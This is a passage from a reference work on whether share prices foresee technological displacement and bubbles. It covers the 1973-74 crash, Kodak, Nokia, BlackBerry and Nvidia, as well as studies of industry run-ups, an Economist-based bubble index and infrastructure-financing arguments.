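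The later returns on small companies' shares also count against the theory. From 1974 to 1982 these shares beat those of large companies by a factor of nearly four. Jovanovic attributes this to large companies' resistance to computers. But if investors had understood in 1973 that smaller companies would adapt better, they would have bid up small-company shares immediately, and buyers would not have earned such high returns over the next eight years. Either these shares carried much more risk, or investors recognised the winners only gradually, as they later did with Nvidia.

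### The oil shock as a rival explanation

Hobijn and Jovanovic give three reasons to doubt that oil caused the crash:

- The large oil shock of 1979 had no visible effect on share values relative to GDP.
- Oil was a small part of most companies' costs, and shares in sectors that used a lot of it did not fall further than others.
- Expensive oil should hurt profits most in the first few years, before companies find substitutes. Share prices should then have fallen by less than current earnings, but they fell by much more.

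One estimate supports them. The economist Chao Wei calculated that higher energy costs alone would have reduced share values by only about 2%.

But oil could have done more damage by making old machines obsolete. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2010), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, modelled companies that respond to expensive energy by switching to machines that use less of it. The old machines lose value because companies cannot turn them into anything else. In the model, this loss explains about a third of the fall in companies' market value relative to their physical assets (Tobin's q), and more than half once the model includes government subsidies for new equipment. They also found that how much each sector later cut its energy use helps explain which sectors' shares fell most. Hobijn and Jovanovic had looked at how much oil each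 sector used before the crisis, so both results can be true.

Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, tested the computer theory. In the paper's model, existing machines sell for less than new ones of the same kind only if companies have stopped buying the new ones. News of a future technology could therefore depress share prices for years only if companies stopped investing in existing technology as soon as they heard it. With realistic parameter values, the news has no effect on Tobin's q.

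If the new technology arrives in the model, share prices can fall as far as they really did, but investment also doubles and the economy booms. The American economy of the mid-1970s stagnated instead. When Peralta-Alva added the productivity slowdown in older industries at the time, the model matched the wider economy, but share values fell by only 20%. In reality they fell by about 50%, and by at least 30% in every broad industry.

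Computers may therefore have contributed to the crash, but the crash is weak evidence that investors can foresee displacement a decade ahead. Hobijn and Jovanovic's theory does explain why a stock market index can fall on good news about technology. An index contains only listed companies, which may have the most to lose.

### Kodak

Kodak engineer Steven Sasson built the first digital camera in 1975. Kodak's shares reached their record price of $94.75 in February 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What Will Develop a Better Kodak*. The company filed for bankruptcy on January 19, 2012, less than two weeks after its shares closed at 37 cents (Dobbin 2012, *Former trailblazer Kodak files for Chapter 11*).

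At the peak price, Kodak was worth about $31 billion, or 24 times its 1996 profit of $1.29 billion. The shares fell later in 1997, mainly because of competition in film. Fuji, its Japanese rival, cut prices by 20%, and Kodak's share of the American market dropped from 80.1% to 74.7% in a year. Kodak's profit for 1997 was $5 million (Saylor Academy's *Rivalry with Fujifilm*). This figure exaggerates the damage, because Kodak had earned $749 million by the end of September, before taking a large restructuring charge.

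Kodak's profits recovered to about $1.4 billion in each of the next three years, higher than before the share price peaked. World film sales kept growing until about 2000 and then collapsed, and Kodak's profit fell to $76 million in 2001. By March 2003, almost nine years before the bankruptcy, investors valued Kodak at $8.3 billion, or about $29 a share, nearly 70% below the peak.

Whether the 1997 price was a mistake depends on how likely Kodak was to adapt. Suppose film would earn $1.3 billion a year for ten more years and then nothing. At a discount rate of 8%, Kodak would have been worth about $8.7 billion. If it adapted and its profits grew by 5% a year forever, it would have been worth about $43 billion. A price of $31 billion then implies about a two-in-three chance that Kodak would adapt.

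Investors had some reason for optimism. Kodak spent $4 billion on digital technology in the 1990s and led the world in digital photography, with sales of $1.5 billion, but it was losing more than $100 million a year on them. Willy Shih, who joined Kodak in 1997 and ran its consumer digital business, explains why in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*. To make colour film, Kodak coated plastic with up to 24 layers of chemicals in complete darkness, and only two other companies could seriously compete. But any good engineer could build a digital camera from widely available parts. Shih says Kodak's senior managers understood the threat and tracked how fast digital cameras were replacing film, but they had no other product that could earn as much. In a reply to the article, a former Kodak engineer said the company had held back any digital product that might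 hurt film sales.

A two-in-three chance therefore looks too optimistic even for 1997, because investors could already see that leading the digital market did not make money. But the price was not absurd, because Kodak did win a leading share of the digital camera market. Camera phones then destroyed that market too, which few people had expected in 1997.

Investors' optimism ten years later is harder to defend. Kodak was then betting on inkjet printers, a market with much stronger competitors, and analysts doubted it would succeed. Yet its shares cost 22 times the next year's expected earnings, according to Kiplinger's *Eastman Kodak* at the time.

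### What analysts wrote about

Mary Benner, then at the Wharton School, read reports by securities analysts, who study companies and advise investors on their shares. The reports covered established companies threatened by digital photography, such as Kodak, or by internet telephony, such as Verizon. In *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities* (2008), Benner found that the reports largely failed to mention the new technologies.

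Benner's follow-up, *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change* (2010), found that analysts paid much more attention to companies' plans to extend the old technology than to their plans to adopt the new one. Kodak's Advantix, a camera system launched in 1996 that used an improved kind of film, extended the old technology. According to INFORMS's *Securities Analysts' Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010), analysts were also reluctant to recommend established companies that adopted the new technology, which may have made it harder for those companies to compete.

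Kodak's losses on digital cameras suggest that analysts may have been right to doubt that these companies could make money from the new technology, but that doubt should have made them more worried about the old business. Their main job was to forecast earnings for the next year or two, when film would still provide nearly all of Kodak's profit. The Motley Fool (1997) reported in September that Goldman Sachs had just rated Kodak's shares a "buy" and expected earnings of $4.90 a share in 1998. Kodak earned $4.24, but even a perfect forecast for 1998 would have given no hint of what happened three years later.

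Benner studied analysts' reports rather than investors' beliefs, and large investors do their own research. The findings show that analysts gave shareholders little help in judging the threat, but share prices may still have reflected it.

### Nokia and BlackBerry

Apple announced the iPhone on January 9, 2007, and began selling it on June 29. Nokia of Finland was then the largest maker of mobile phones. Research In Motion, the Canadian company later renamed BlackBerry, sold phones popular for business email, which had small keyboards. Both companies' shares kept rising after the iPhone went on sale.

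| | Nokia | BlackBerry |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share price after the iPhone's launch | About €28.60, late 2007 | About $145, June 2008 |
| Value of the company at that price | About €110 billion | About $82 billion |
| Sales | €51.1 billion (2007) | $6.0 billion (year to March 1, 2008) |
| Profit | €7.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Share price relative to earnings | 16 | 64 |
| Later low | Under €1.50, July 2012 | Under $7, September 2012 |

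Nokia's price was low for a company whose sales had grown by about a quarter in a year, and less than half its level in the telecom boom of 2000. Excluding a one-off gain of about €1.9 billion, the price was about 21 times 2007 profit. At a discount rate of 8%, profits had to grow by a little over 3% a year to justify that price.

Nokia's share price in 2007 looks badly wrong now, but it was reasonable given what people could know then. An investor who saw a one in five chance that Nokia's profits would disappear after five years would have valued the shares only about 16% lower than one who saw no such risk. The price was a clear mistake only if investors should have thought collapse much more likely than that. Nokia sold 437 million phones in 2007, while Apple sold fewer than 4 million iPhones, all of them expensive. Cheap Android phones later took most of Nokia's customers, but Google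 didn't announce Android until November 2007, and nobody could buy an Android phone until 2008.

BlackBerry's price is much harder to justify. By the same calculation as for RCA's 1929 peak, BlackBerry would have had to earn about $11.8 billion a year by 2018, nine times its latest profit. Smartphones turned out to be profitable enough for this, since Apple has earned far more from them. But buyers were assuming that BlackBerry would be one of the biggest winners, and the price left almost no room for the possibility that Apple would win. Apple had entered the market a year earlier as a strong competitor, had already said that it would open its phone to other companies' apps, and had just announced a cheaper model. In terms of the table of errors at the start of this reference, buyers were right about the technology but wrong about which firm would win.

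Investors noticed the iPhone right away. BlackBerry's shares fell about 8% on the day Apple announced it, while Apple's rose by about as much. But on the day the iPhone went on sale, BlackBerry's shares jumped by about a fifth because the company had reported excellent results the evening before. Someone who sold BlackBerry short after Apple's announcement was right about the company's future, but by June 2008 the share price had more than tripled.

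Investors then changed their minds well before BlackBerry's profits fell. The company earned a record $3.4 billion in the year to February 2011, more than two and a half times as much as in the year before the share price peaked. By then the shares sold for less than half their peak price, or about ten times earnings. Shareholders evidently expected trouble but underestimated it, since the shares lost about 90% of their remaining value by September 2012. Software companies' shares also fell in early 2026 because investors feared AI would reduce future profits.

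### Why profits can rise until shortly before a collapse

BlackBerry's share of world smartphone sales fell from about 20% in 2009 to 16% in 2010, but the company sold over a third more phones because the whole market grew by more than 70%. A company can lose customers to a competitor for years and still report record profits if the market grows fast enough.

A simple example shows how suddenly this can end. Suppose a market has sales of $100 million a year and grows by 5% a year. Sales of a new technology start at $1 million and double every year, and established companies make the remaining sales.

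| Year | Whole market | New technology | Established companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $1 million | $99 million |
| 1 | $105 million | $2 million | $103 million |
| 2 | $110 million | $4 million | $106 million |
| 3 | $116 million | $8 million | $108 million |
| 4 | $122 million | $16 million | $106 million |
| 5 | $128 million | $32 million | $96 million |
| 6 | $134 million | $64 million | $70 million |
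| 7 | $141 million | $128 million | $13 million |

The established companies have record sales in year 3, when the new technology has only 7% of the market, but four years later they have lost almost all of those sales. Their profits would probably fall even faster than their sales, because a factory costs nearly as much to run when it makes less. Shih recalls that a year's sales of one type of Kodak film eventually fell below the smallest batch the factory could make economically.

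Profits can also rise because a company is shrinking. Kodak reported a profit of $676 million in 2007, but it would have made a loss if it had not sold its medical imaging business that year.

If profits move in line with sales, all profits go to shareholders and the discount rate is 8%, the established companies in the example are worth only 2.3 times their yearly profit in year 3. But if the new technology stops gaining ground that year and keeps its 7% of the market, they are worth 35 times their profit. Their year 3 accounts are the same in both cases. An investor who thinks the two outcomes equally likely should pay about 19 times profit, an ordinary price for a healthy company. A price like that may mean that investors have not noticed the threat, or that they see it and think the company has an even chance of surviving.

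## Nvidia and deep learning, 2012–2024

Nvidia, which made graphics chips for video games, was worth $7.65 billion at the end of 2012 and $3.29 trillion at the end of 2024, according to Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*. Most of the rise came from deep learning, a method of training neural networks on examples. Specialists knew by late 2012 that deep learning worked and that Nvidia's chips suited it. The 2012 share price may have been a fair price for a very unlikely success, although it looks like a terrible forecast given the later rise and what specialists already knew.

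### AlexNet and the 2012 share price

In autumn 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an annual image-recognition contest with a neural network called AlexNet. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from about 1.2 million labelled examples. The right answer was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers trained AlexNet for five or six days on two Nvidia graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each at launch. They wrote that they could get better results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets.

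Nvidia's shares did not react to AlexNet. They traded between $11.83 and $15.22 in the three months to late October 2012 and between $11.15 and $13.19 in the next three, according to NVIDIA's *2013 Annual Review, Notice of Annual Meeting, Proxy Statement and Form 10-K* (2013). In a letter to shareholders in April 2013, the chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted a hand-held games device, chips for phones and tablets, and a system for streaming graphics from data centres, but did not mention neural networks.

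The letter did describe CUDA, software that lets programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips for calculations other than graphics. People had downloaded it 1.7 million times, and more than 600 universities taught it. An investor who had read about AlexNet could have worked out that neural networks needed this kind of chip and that researchers already knew how to program Nvidia's.

The price was low even for a games company. Nvidia's profit for the year to January 2013 was $562.5 million (NVIDIA (2013)), so the shares cost about 14 times earnings. Nearly half of its market value was cash, so the business itself cost only seven times earnings. At a discount rate of 10%, that price makes sense if profits shrink by about 4% a year forever. Investors had reasons to be gloomy, because sales of personal computers were falling and Intel was building graphics into its processors. But they were apparently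 paying little or nothing for the chance of a large new business.

### From AlexNet to ChatGPT

The revenue figures below come from Macrotrends' *NVIDIA Revenue 2010-2025*. They cover the financial year that ended the following January, except in the May 2023 row, which covers the year to April. The last column compares the share price with earnings over the same period, using figures from Nvidia and ProfitBridge's *NVIDIA PE Ratio 2012-2026*.

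| Date | What had just happened | Market value | Revenue | Price relative to earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | AlexNet won its contest | $7.65 billion | $4.3 billion | 14 |
| End of 2016 | Data-centre sales more than doubled | $57.5 billion | $6.9 billion | 41 |
| End of 2018 | Shares more than halved in three months | $81.4 billion | $11.7 billion | 20 |
| End of 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | $359.5 billion | $27.0 billion | 84 |
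| May 25, 2023 | Nvidia forecast a huge rise in sales | About $940 billion | $25.9 billion | About 200 |
| End of 2024 | Revenue more than doubled for a second year | $3.29 trillion | $130.5 billion | 46 |

Investors responded once deep learning began to produce sales. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $339 million to $830 million in the year to January 2017, and the shares more than tripled during 2016. But data centres supplied only 12% of revenue, and the company's results still depended mostly on games.

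Cryptocurrency miners had also been buying graphics cards, and in late 2018 they stopped. Nvidia's quarterly revenue fell 31%, and its shares fell 56% from the year's high to the year's low. Data-centre sales still grew about 50% that year. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group whose founder was betting heavily on AI, had bought about $4 billion of Nvidia shares in 2017 and sold them all in early 2019.

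The shares fell again in 2022, to 66% below their 2021 high, as interest rates rose and sales of gaming graphics cards slumped. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and anyone could try it for free. Nvidia's shares fell by about 14% in the following month, then more than doubled by late May 2023.

On May 24, 2023, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $11 billion for the quarter to July, while analysts had expected $7.15 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Mehta and Nellis (2023) reported for Reuters that the company was increasing supply to meet demand for the chips behind ChatGPT and similar services. The shares rose 24% the next day, adding about $180 billion to Nvidia's market value.

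The new price was about 200 times past earnings but only 13 times what Nvidia went on to earn in the year to January 2025. Buyers at the end of 2022 had done better still, paying 12 times the next year's profit.

### What chance would have made the 2012 price fair?

A dollar invested in Nvidia at the end of 2012 grew to about $475 by the end of 2024, a return of 67% a year. These figures use prices from Macrotrends' *NVIDIA*, adjusted for share splits and dividends.

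Suppose investors in 2012 required 10.1% a year, the average return on American shares over the past century. They then needed to expect $3.17 after twelve years for each dollar invested. If p is the probability of the 475-fold rise, and m is what a dollar would become on average in all other cases, the price was fair when

475p + m(1 − p) = 3.17

| If Nvidia did not succeed, a dollar would become | Probability that makes the price fair |
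|---|---|
| $0 | 0.67%, or 1 in 150 |
| $1 | 0.46%, or 1 in 220 |
| $2 | 0.25%, or 1 in 400 |

The first row is an upper limit, because a share's value can't fall below zero. If investors required a return of 15% a year because Nvidia was risky, the limit would rise to about 1.1%. Ending in 2024 doesn't exaggerate Nvidia's rise much, since the company was worth $3.65 trillion in November 2026, even after that autumn's fall.

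A 2% chance of the same outcome would have been worth about $23 billion in 2012, three times Nvidia's market value. So anyone who says the price was wrong has to show that investors should have put the chance nearer to 1 in 50 than 1 in 200, and nobody can estimate the odds of a single unprecedented event that precisely.

An investor who was sure that neural networks would matter could still have thought Nvidia's rise very unlikely, because several other things also had to go right. Between 2012 and 2024, Nvidia's revenue grew 30-fold, its profit margin rose from 13% to 56%, and investors went from paying 14 times earnings to paying more than 40. The investor might have estimated a 20% chance that deep learning would create demand on this scale by 2024, a 20% chance that Nvidia would then dominate the market, and a 15% chance that it would still have such high margins despite competition.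 Multiplying these gives a combined chance of 0.6%.

Nvidia's profit margin was perhaps the hardest part to foresee. Nordhaus found that companies usually lose most of the gains from a new technology to customers and imitators, and Google was using AI chips it had designed itself by 2015. In February 2024 the fund manager Rob Arnott told Fortune (2024) that Nvidia's price was another "big market delusion", because early leaders in a new industry rarely stay so far ahead. The shares rose by about another 70% by the end of the year.

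### Why one enormous winner proves little

*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) compares the gains that 29,081 American companies made for their shareholders from 1926 to 2025 with the return on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government. About 59% of the companies did worse than Treasury bills, and another 37% together gained just enough to cancel out those losses. The remaining 1,082 companies, or 3.7%, account for the entire net gain of $91 trillion. Bessembinder's original study, summarised by the W. P. Carey School of Business, put the proportion at 4.3% for the years to 2016.

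Nvidia is an extreme example even in this group, having produced 9.3% of the net gain since 2016. Marginal Revolution's *Which U.S. Stocks Generated the Highest Long-Term Returns?* (2024) quotes an earlier finding by Bessembinder that Nvidia's shareholders had earned 33.38% a year, more than those of any other company with at least 20 years of data.

Results this uneven can arise even if every price is fair. If thousands of shares were each equally likely to rise by 60% or fall by 40% every year, and nobody could predict which would rise, they would be roughly as volatile as Nvidia and return 10% a year on average. After twelve years, the typical share would have lost 22% of its value, while about one in 4,000 would have risen 281-fold. The best 7% of the shares would account for 58% of the total value.

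In hindsight, the biggest winner will always have been very cheap at some point, and someone will probably have recommended it then. Its buyers will also have kept earning high returns long after its first success. An investor who bought Nvidia at the end of 2016, when its data-centre growth was already public, made about 63% a year until the end of 2024. That return is weak evidence that investors were slow to learn, because any share that rises 475-fold will have been a bargain on most of the days along the way.

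### Did investors miss it?

Bessembinder's finding shows only that Nvidia's rise could have happened without a mispricing. If investors did misprice Nvidia, there should be other evidence of it, such as forecasts that were repeatedly too low. The table compares analysts' forecasts from SiliconANGLE, Capital Brief's *Nvidia lifts after results top estimates, stock split* and Value the Markets' *Nvidia's stock market value is up $1 trillion in 2024* (2024) with Nvidia's actual revenue.

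| Period | Analysts expected | Actual revenue | Actual above forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to April 2023 | $6.5 billion | $7.2 billion | 10% |
| Quarter to July 2023 | $7.15 billion | $13.5 billion | 89% |
| Quarter to April 2024 | $24.65 billion | $26.0 billion | 6% |
| Quarter to July 2024 | $26.7 billion | $30.0 billion | 13% |
| Year to January 2025 | $117 billion | $130.5 billion | 12% |

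All five forecasts were too low, the second by an enormous amount. The other four errors are less impressive, because most large American companies beat analysts' forecasts in a typical quarter, partly by giving cautious guidance. Analysts also made large errors in the other direction before ChatGPT was released. In November 2018 they expected revenue of about $3.4 billion for the quarter to January, but Nvidia's revenue was $2.2 billion. In 2022 both Nvidia and the analysts expected about $8.1 billion for the quarter to July, and it was $6.7 billion. Forecasts were therefore too low after ChatGPT, but not throughout the whole period.

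Another way to test whether investors misjudged the technology is to check the performance of companies other than Nvidia that deep-learning specialists favoured between 2012 and 2016. If investors had undervalued the whole technology, these companies should have done well as a group. Ideally the list would come from documents written at the time, since a list made now will lean towards companies that survived.

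Four plausible choices in 2012 were AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips; Intel, the largest chipmaker; Google, which hired AlexNet's designers in 2013; and IBM, which was promoting its Watson system. By the end of 2024, before dividends, AMD's shares had risen about 50-fold, Google's about 11-fold and IBM's about 20%, while Intel's had fallen slightly. Equal investments in all four would have grown about 16-fold, compared with fourfold for the S&P 500. But most of the gain came from AMD, which recovered mainly by making better ordinary processors. Equal investments in the other three would have roughly matched the market.

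Start-ups that designed chips specifically for neural networks did worse. Intel bought one of them, Nervana, in 2016, reportedly for about $400 million, and abandoned its chips in early 2020. Investors valued Graphcore, a British company founded in 2016, at $2.8 billion in 2020, but SoftBank reportedly paid only about $600 million for it in 2024. In January 2025, Nvidia was worth more than twice as much as Intel, AMD, Arm and Broadcom combined (Fortune, 2025). Foreseeing the demand for AI chips was not enough to make money, which supports the view that Nvidia's price in 2012 was reasonable for a long shot.

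The price at the end of 2022 is harder to defend. By then most of the conditions for Nvidia's success had been met. Deep learning worked, nearly everyone who trained large models used Nvidia's chips, and data centres were the company's largest business, with annual sales of $15 billion, still growing by about 40% a year. By the same calculation as before, the price implied at most a 13% chance of what happened over the next two years. Investors' main uncertainty was how many chips customers would order, and how soon. Even Nvidia's managers, who could see the orders coming in, forecast sales of $11 billion for a quarter in which the company sold $13.5 billion.

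## How often new technologies bring bubbles, and whether they can be seen in time

Railways, radio and the internet are famous cases partly because their shares crashed. They can't show how often a new technology leads to a bubble, because few people write histories of technologies whose shares rose steadily or attracted little interest. To estimate the frequency, researchers have to choose a list of technologies before looking at their share prices.

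*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018) examines 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. In 73% of cases, shares in the companies behind the innovation rose rapidly after it went on sale and then fell. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when the public heard more about it at its launch, and when other products could make it more useful, as new games do for a games console.

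The list contains only innovations that turned out to be important, so the 73% is not the chance that any new technology will have a bubble. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, a boom and bust is typical of the technologies that people end up adopting, even if investors make no mistakes. Failed technologies could have bubbles more often or less often.

The study also found that investors who bought when the bubble began and held until it ended did better than the market on average, because the crash usually erased only part of the gain. But these investors held companies whose innovations succeeded, and people who bought near the peak did much worse.

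### Why some technologies never have a boom

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, including many that never had a boom. Radio had a clear boom and bust, while television and the telephone had milder ones. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in insulin, although it transformed the treatment of diabetic children, and no boom and bust in polyester or the laser.

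They think four conditions make a bubble more likely:

- Investors don't know who will profit from the technology, or how. In the early 1920s, the money in radio might have come from broadcasting, from receivers or from transmitting equipment.
- Investors can buy shares in "pure-play" firms, whose fortunes depend mainly on the new technology.
- The technology makes a good story. Human flight did, but Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic, did not. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public for the first time.
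- Many of the buyers are novices.

The early telephone illustrates the first condition. In mid-1879 the National Bell Telephone Company could sell shares with a face value of $100 for only about $50, partly because Western Union, the leading telegraph company, was about to compete with it. The two companies then agreed to stay out of each other's business, and within months National Bell sold its last shares for $600 each. The price of its successor's shares doubled between October 1881 and March 1883, then halved by summer 1884, while other inventors were challenging Bell's patents in court. After the Supreme Court upheld the patents, the shares settled at $200 to $230 (Goldfarb and Kirsch).

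Electric street lighting offers a better comparison, because it led to a bubble in London but not in Cleveland, Ohio. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps in 1879. A small group of wealthy local businessmen financed his company and its main competitors, and few of the shares changed hands. About forty dubious lighting companies also tried to raise money in Cleveland, apparently without much success. In London, where a company had bought the rights to Brush's system, investors put £7 million into electrical companies in the first five months of 1882. Shares in the London company then lost £600,000 of their value in three days in May. Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference to the London Stock Exchange, which listed small companies and settled trades only once a fortnight, so people could buy shares they could not yet pay for.

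After developing their theory on the first 58 technologies, Goldfarb and Kirsch tested it on 30 more recent ones, including the internet and liquid crystal displays. They accept that the four conditions only change the odds of a bubble, and they discuss technologies for which the theory wrongly predicted one.

The evidence about novices is the least convincing. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if it came with an influx of novice investors and a popular story, so every bubble has novices by definition. If any steep rise and collapse counts as a bubble, novices seem less important. Experienced investors supplied most of the capital in the Railway Mania, and institutions bought technology shares heavily until March 2000.

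### What happens after an industry's shares double

Eugene Fama objects to the word "bubble" because people can apply it only in hindsight. He defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable steep fall, and says nobody has found a reliable way to predict such a fall. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this claim on American industries in *Bubbles for Fama* (2017). They looked for every case between 1928 and 2012 in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required the shares to be up by at least 50% over five years.

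They found 40 of these run-ups and followed each industry for two more years. If its shares fell by 40% or more from any point in that time, they counted the fall as a crash.

| Outcome | Number of run-ups | Average return after one year | Average return after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 21 | −5% | −42% |
| No crash | 19 | +21% | +46% |
| All run-ups | 40 | +7% | 0% |

The crash rate was 53%, compared with 14% for all industries over all two-year periods. Among the 15 industries that had risen by 150% or more, it was 80%. Outside the United States, Greenwood and colleagues found 107 run-ups in 31 countries, of which 53 ended in a crash.

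Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. The American and foreign industries that had doubled did no worse, on average, than the rest of the market over the next two years. Some kept rising. Health care shares doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for another three years.

Frequent crashes do not show that prices were wrong if average returns were normal. The young firm at the start of this reference, for example, was fairly priced at $9.3 billion despite a 95% chance of becoming worthless. After rises of 150% or more, American shares did return about 10 percentage points less than the market over two years, but this is weak evidence because there were only 15 cases.

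### Betting against the doubled industries

Suppose an investor had sold short $100 of shares in each of the 40 industries as soon as it qualified, and closed each position two years later. The average profit would have been

(21/40) × $42 − (19/40) × $46 = $22.05 − $21.85 = $0.20

The investor would have predicted a crash every time, been right more often than not, and made 20 cents per $100. With these payoffs, the investor breaks even if the chance of a crash is 46/(42 + 46), or 52.3%, almost exactly how often crashes happened. Interest on the money from the sales might have added about $10 over the two years, at the Treasury bill rates of the time, but the investor would also have had to pay to borrow the shares.

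The timing was worse than the average suggests. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices first rose another 30% on average and peaked about six months after the industry had qualified. An investor who bet $100 on one of these crashes would typically have been down $30 before making anything. With precious metals in the late 1970s, the loss would have reached $107, more than the stake. German technology shares qualified in March 1998, 23 months before they peaked. Closing all 40 positions after one year would have lost about $7 on each.

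The same figures are more useful to people who already own the shares. Owners who sold and bought the whole market instead would have given up no return on average and avoided a roughly even chance of a crash. When the industry did crash, they would still have lost an average of 13% over the two years, because the whole market fell too.

### Signs that a crash is coming

Greenwood and colleagues also tested whether investors could have told the 21 crashes from the other 19 cases in advance. Before a crash, share prices had usually become more volatile, companies had issued more new shares, newer companies had outperformed older ones, and prices had accelerated, with more of the rise coming in a sudden burst. These four signs also predicted lower returns, which someone betting against the industry needs. Heavy trading didn't distinguish the crashes, because it was common in both groups. Sales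 growth didn't distinguish them either in the American data.

If these signs could pick out industries with a 70% chance of a crash, and the payoffs stayed the same, the average profit on the bet would rise from 20 cents to $15.60. The investor would still lose $46 in three cases out of ten.

It is hard to know how far to trust the signs. Anyone who tests many signs on 40 cases will find some that work by luck. Greenwood and colleagues corrected for this and still found at least five that predicted returns. Volatility and share issues also helped to predict crashes abroad. But the 40 cases are not independent, since four belong to the technology boom of the late 1990s and several others to the boom of the 1920s. The signs may therefore partly reflect what those two booms had in common.

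In January 2026 Robin Greenwood applied the signs to AI for the American radio network NPR and said it looked like an "early bubble". Guo (2026), who reported this, added that the signs were not conclusive. American AI shares peaked in October 2026.

### Nearly 800,000 articles from The Economist

Newspapers might contain warnings that prices do not. For *Crying Wolf* (2026), Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis used large language models to read 795,964 articles from *The Economist*, published between 1843 and 2013 according to newmoney's Greek news report *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. They then used 22 known bubbles in ten countries to build an index of how strongly the articles suggested a bubble. The most useful clues included worries about high valuations, warnings from regulators and descriptions of euphoric markets.

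On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market crash within six months. Crashes followed 5.7% of the time, so a reader who took the warnings literally would have expected about three and a half times as many crashes as occurred.

Unusually intense warnings were still informative, because the Nasdaq tended to have lower returns over the one and two years after them, even after allowing for valuations, interest rates and inflation. But the index began only in 1971, so this result probably depends heavily on a single event, the crash that began in 2000.

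When a random month from a bubble was compared with a random month from a normal period, the index was higher in the bubble month 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. For the dot-com bubble the figure was 94%. The language models may have had an unfair advantage, because they had already learned about past bubbles in training. For example, the training data of a model reading a 1999 article about internet shares may have included what happened to those shares later.

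Kurir's *Svetu preti finansijski krah*, a Serbian report on the study, lists some of the index's readings:

| Date | Estimated chance of a bubble |
|---|---|
| 1889, before the Baring banking crisis | 89% |
| 2000 | 92% |
| 2007 | 97% |
| September 2026 | 97% |

Two other versions of the model gave a chance of only about 40% for September 2026, still well above the historical average. None of these figures is the chance of an imminent crash. In the past, warnings often came months or years before prices peaked.

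Other research suggests most of the press is less gloomy than *The Economist*. According to the investment website The Evidence-Based Investor, Greenwood and Stolborg found that newspapers write more about an asset as its price rises but seldom warn about it. They also found very few real pessimists among investors during bubbles, which would help explain why prices can climb so far.

### Why a regulator can use a weak warning

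An index like this can be useful to a financial regulator even if an investor cannot profit from it. Suppose it gives a warning before 80% of crashes, and also in 20% of the six-month periods that no crash follows. If crashes follow 5.7% of all periods, 1,000 periods will produce about 46 correct warnings and 189 false ones. The chance of a crash after a warning is therefore about 20%, compared with 5.7% overall.

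That is far below the 52% that the short seller needed to break even. But a regulator can make banks hold more capital or limit how much people can borrow to buy shares. If each such response costs the economy $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of damage when a crash comes, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash is above 10%. Over the 1,000 periods, the regulator would spend $235 billion and prevent $460 billion of damage. The exact date also matters less to the regulator, because a bank with more capital is still safer if the crash comes a year late, while a short seller may have run out of money by then.

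Too many false warnings can still do harm, because people stop listening. Timing also matters. In the model in *The Boy Who Cried Bubble* (Asako and Ueda, 2014), an early public warning can shorten a bubble, but a late one can make it last longer.

Regulators and investors can also read the same market differently because they worry about different things. *AI Bubble*, an article from the Shanghai business school CEIBS, reports that on the same day in October 2025, the Bank of England warned that share prices could fall and a report from the investment bank Goldman Sachs reached a different conclusion.

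### Do bubbles pay for lasting infrastructure?

Some economists think regulators should not try too hard to prevent technology bubbles. The best-known argument comes from Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), which describes five technological revolutions since 1771, from cotton mills to computers. In Perez's account, each begins with an "installation" period of two or three decades, when investors become overexcited and pay for far more infrastructure than anyone yet needs. A crash follows, and then a "deployment" period, when the rest of the economy learns to use the now-cheap infrastructure. Society keeps the railways or cables even though the original shareholders lose money.

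*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* provides some evidence for the first part of this. It found that companies typically raised new money from shareholders during a bubble, and that they raised more when the bubble was bigger.

The economist Morck argues that societies chronically invest too little in innovation, so a mania that draws money into a new technology may leave the whole economy better off, even though investors lose. Suppose a cable costs $100 million to lay and will be worth $300 million to society, but its owners can collect only $60 million of that. Investors who foresee this won't build it, but investors who wrongly expect to collect $120 million will. They will lose $40 million, while society as a whole will have a net gain of $200 million.

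But overexcited investors also pay for projects that are bad for everyone. A second railway between the same two towns may mostly take passengers from the first and so add little for society. Investors wasted a great deal of money this way in the Railway Mania and the American telecom boom. Useful things that survived a crash don't show that the boom was a good way to pay for them.

A crash can also delay the technology. After the London lighting bubble of 1882, Parliament passed a restrictive law with the support of the gas companies, and Goldfarb and Kirsch say that London still lacked electric light well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had it. In Cleveland, a few rich people who meant to keep their shares had funded electric lighting without a bubble.

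Perez's scheme is also hard to test because it has only five cases, and historians can choose the dates of each revolution after seeing when the crash came. The internet fits awkwardly because another crash followed the one in 2000, in 2008, and Perez later treated the two as halves of one event.

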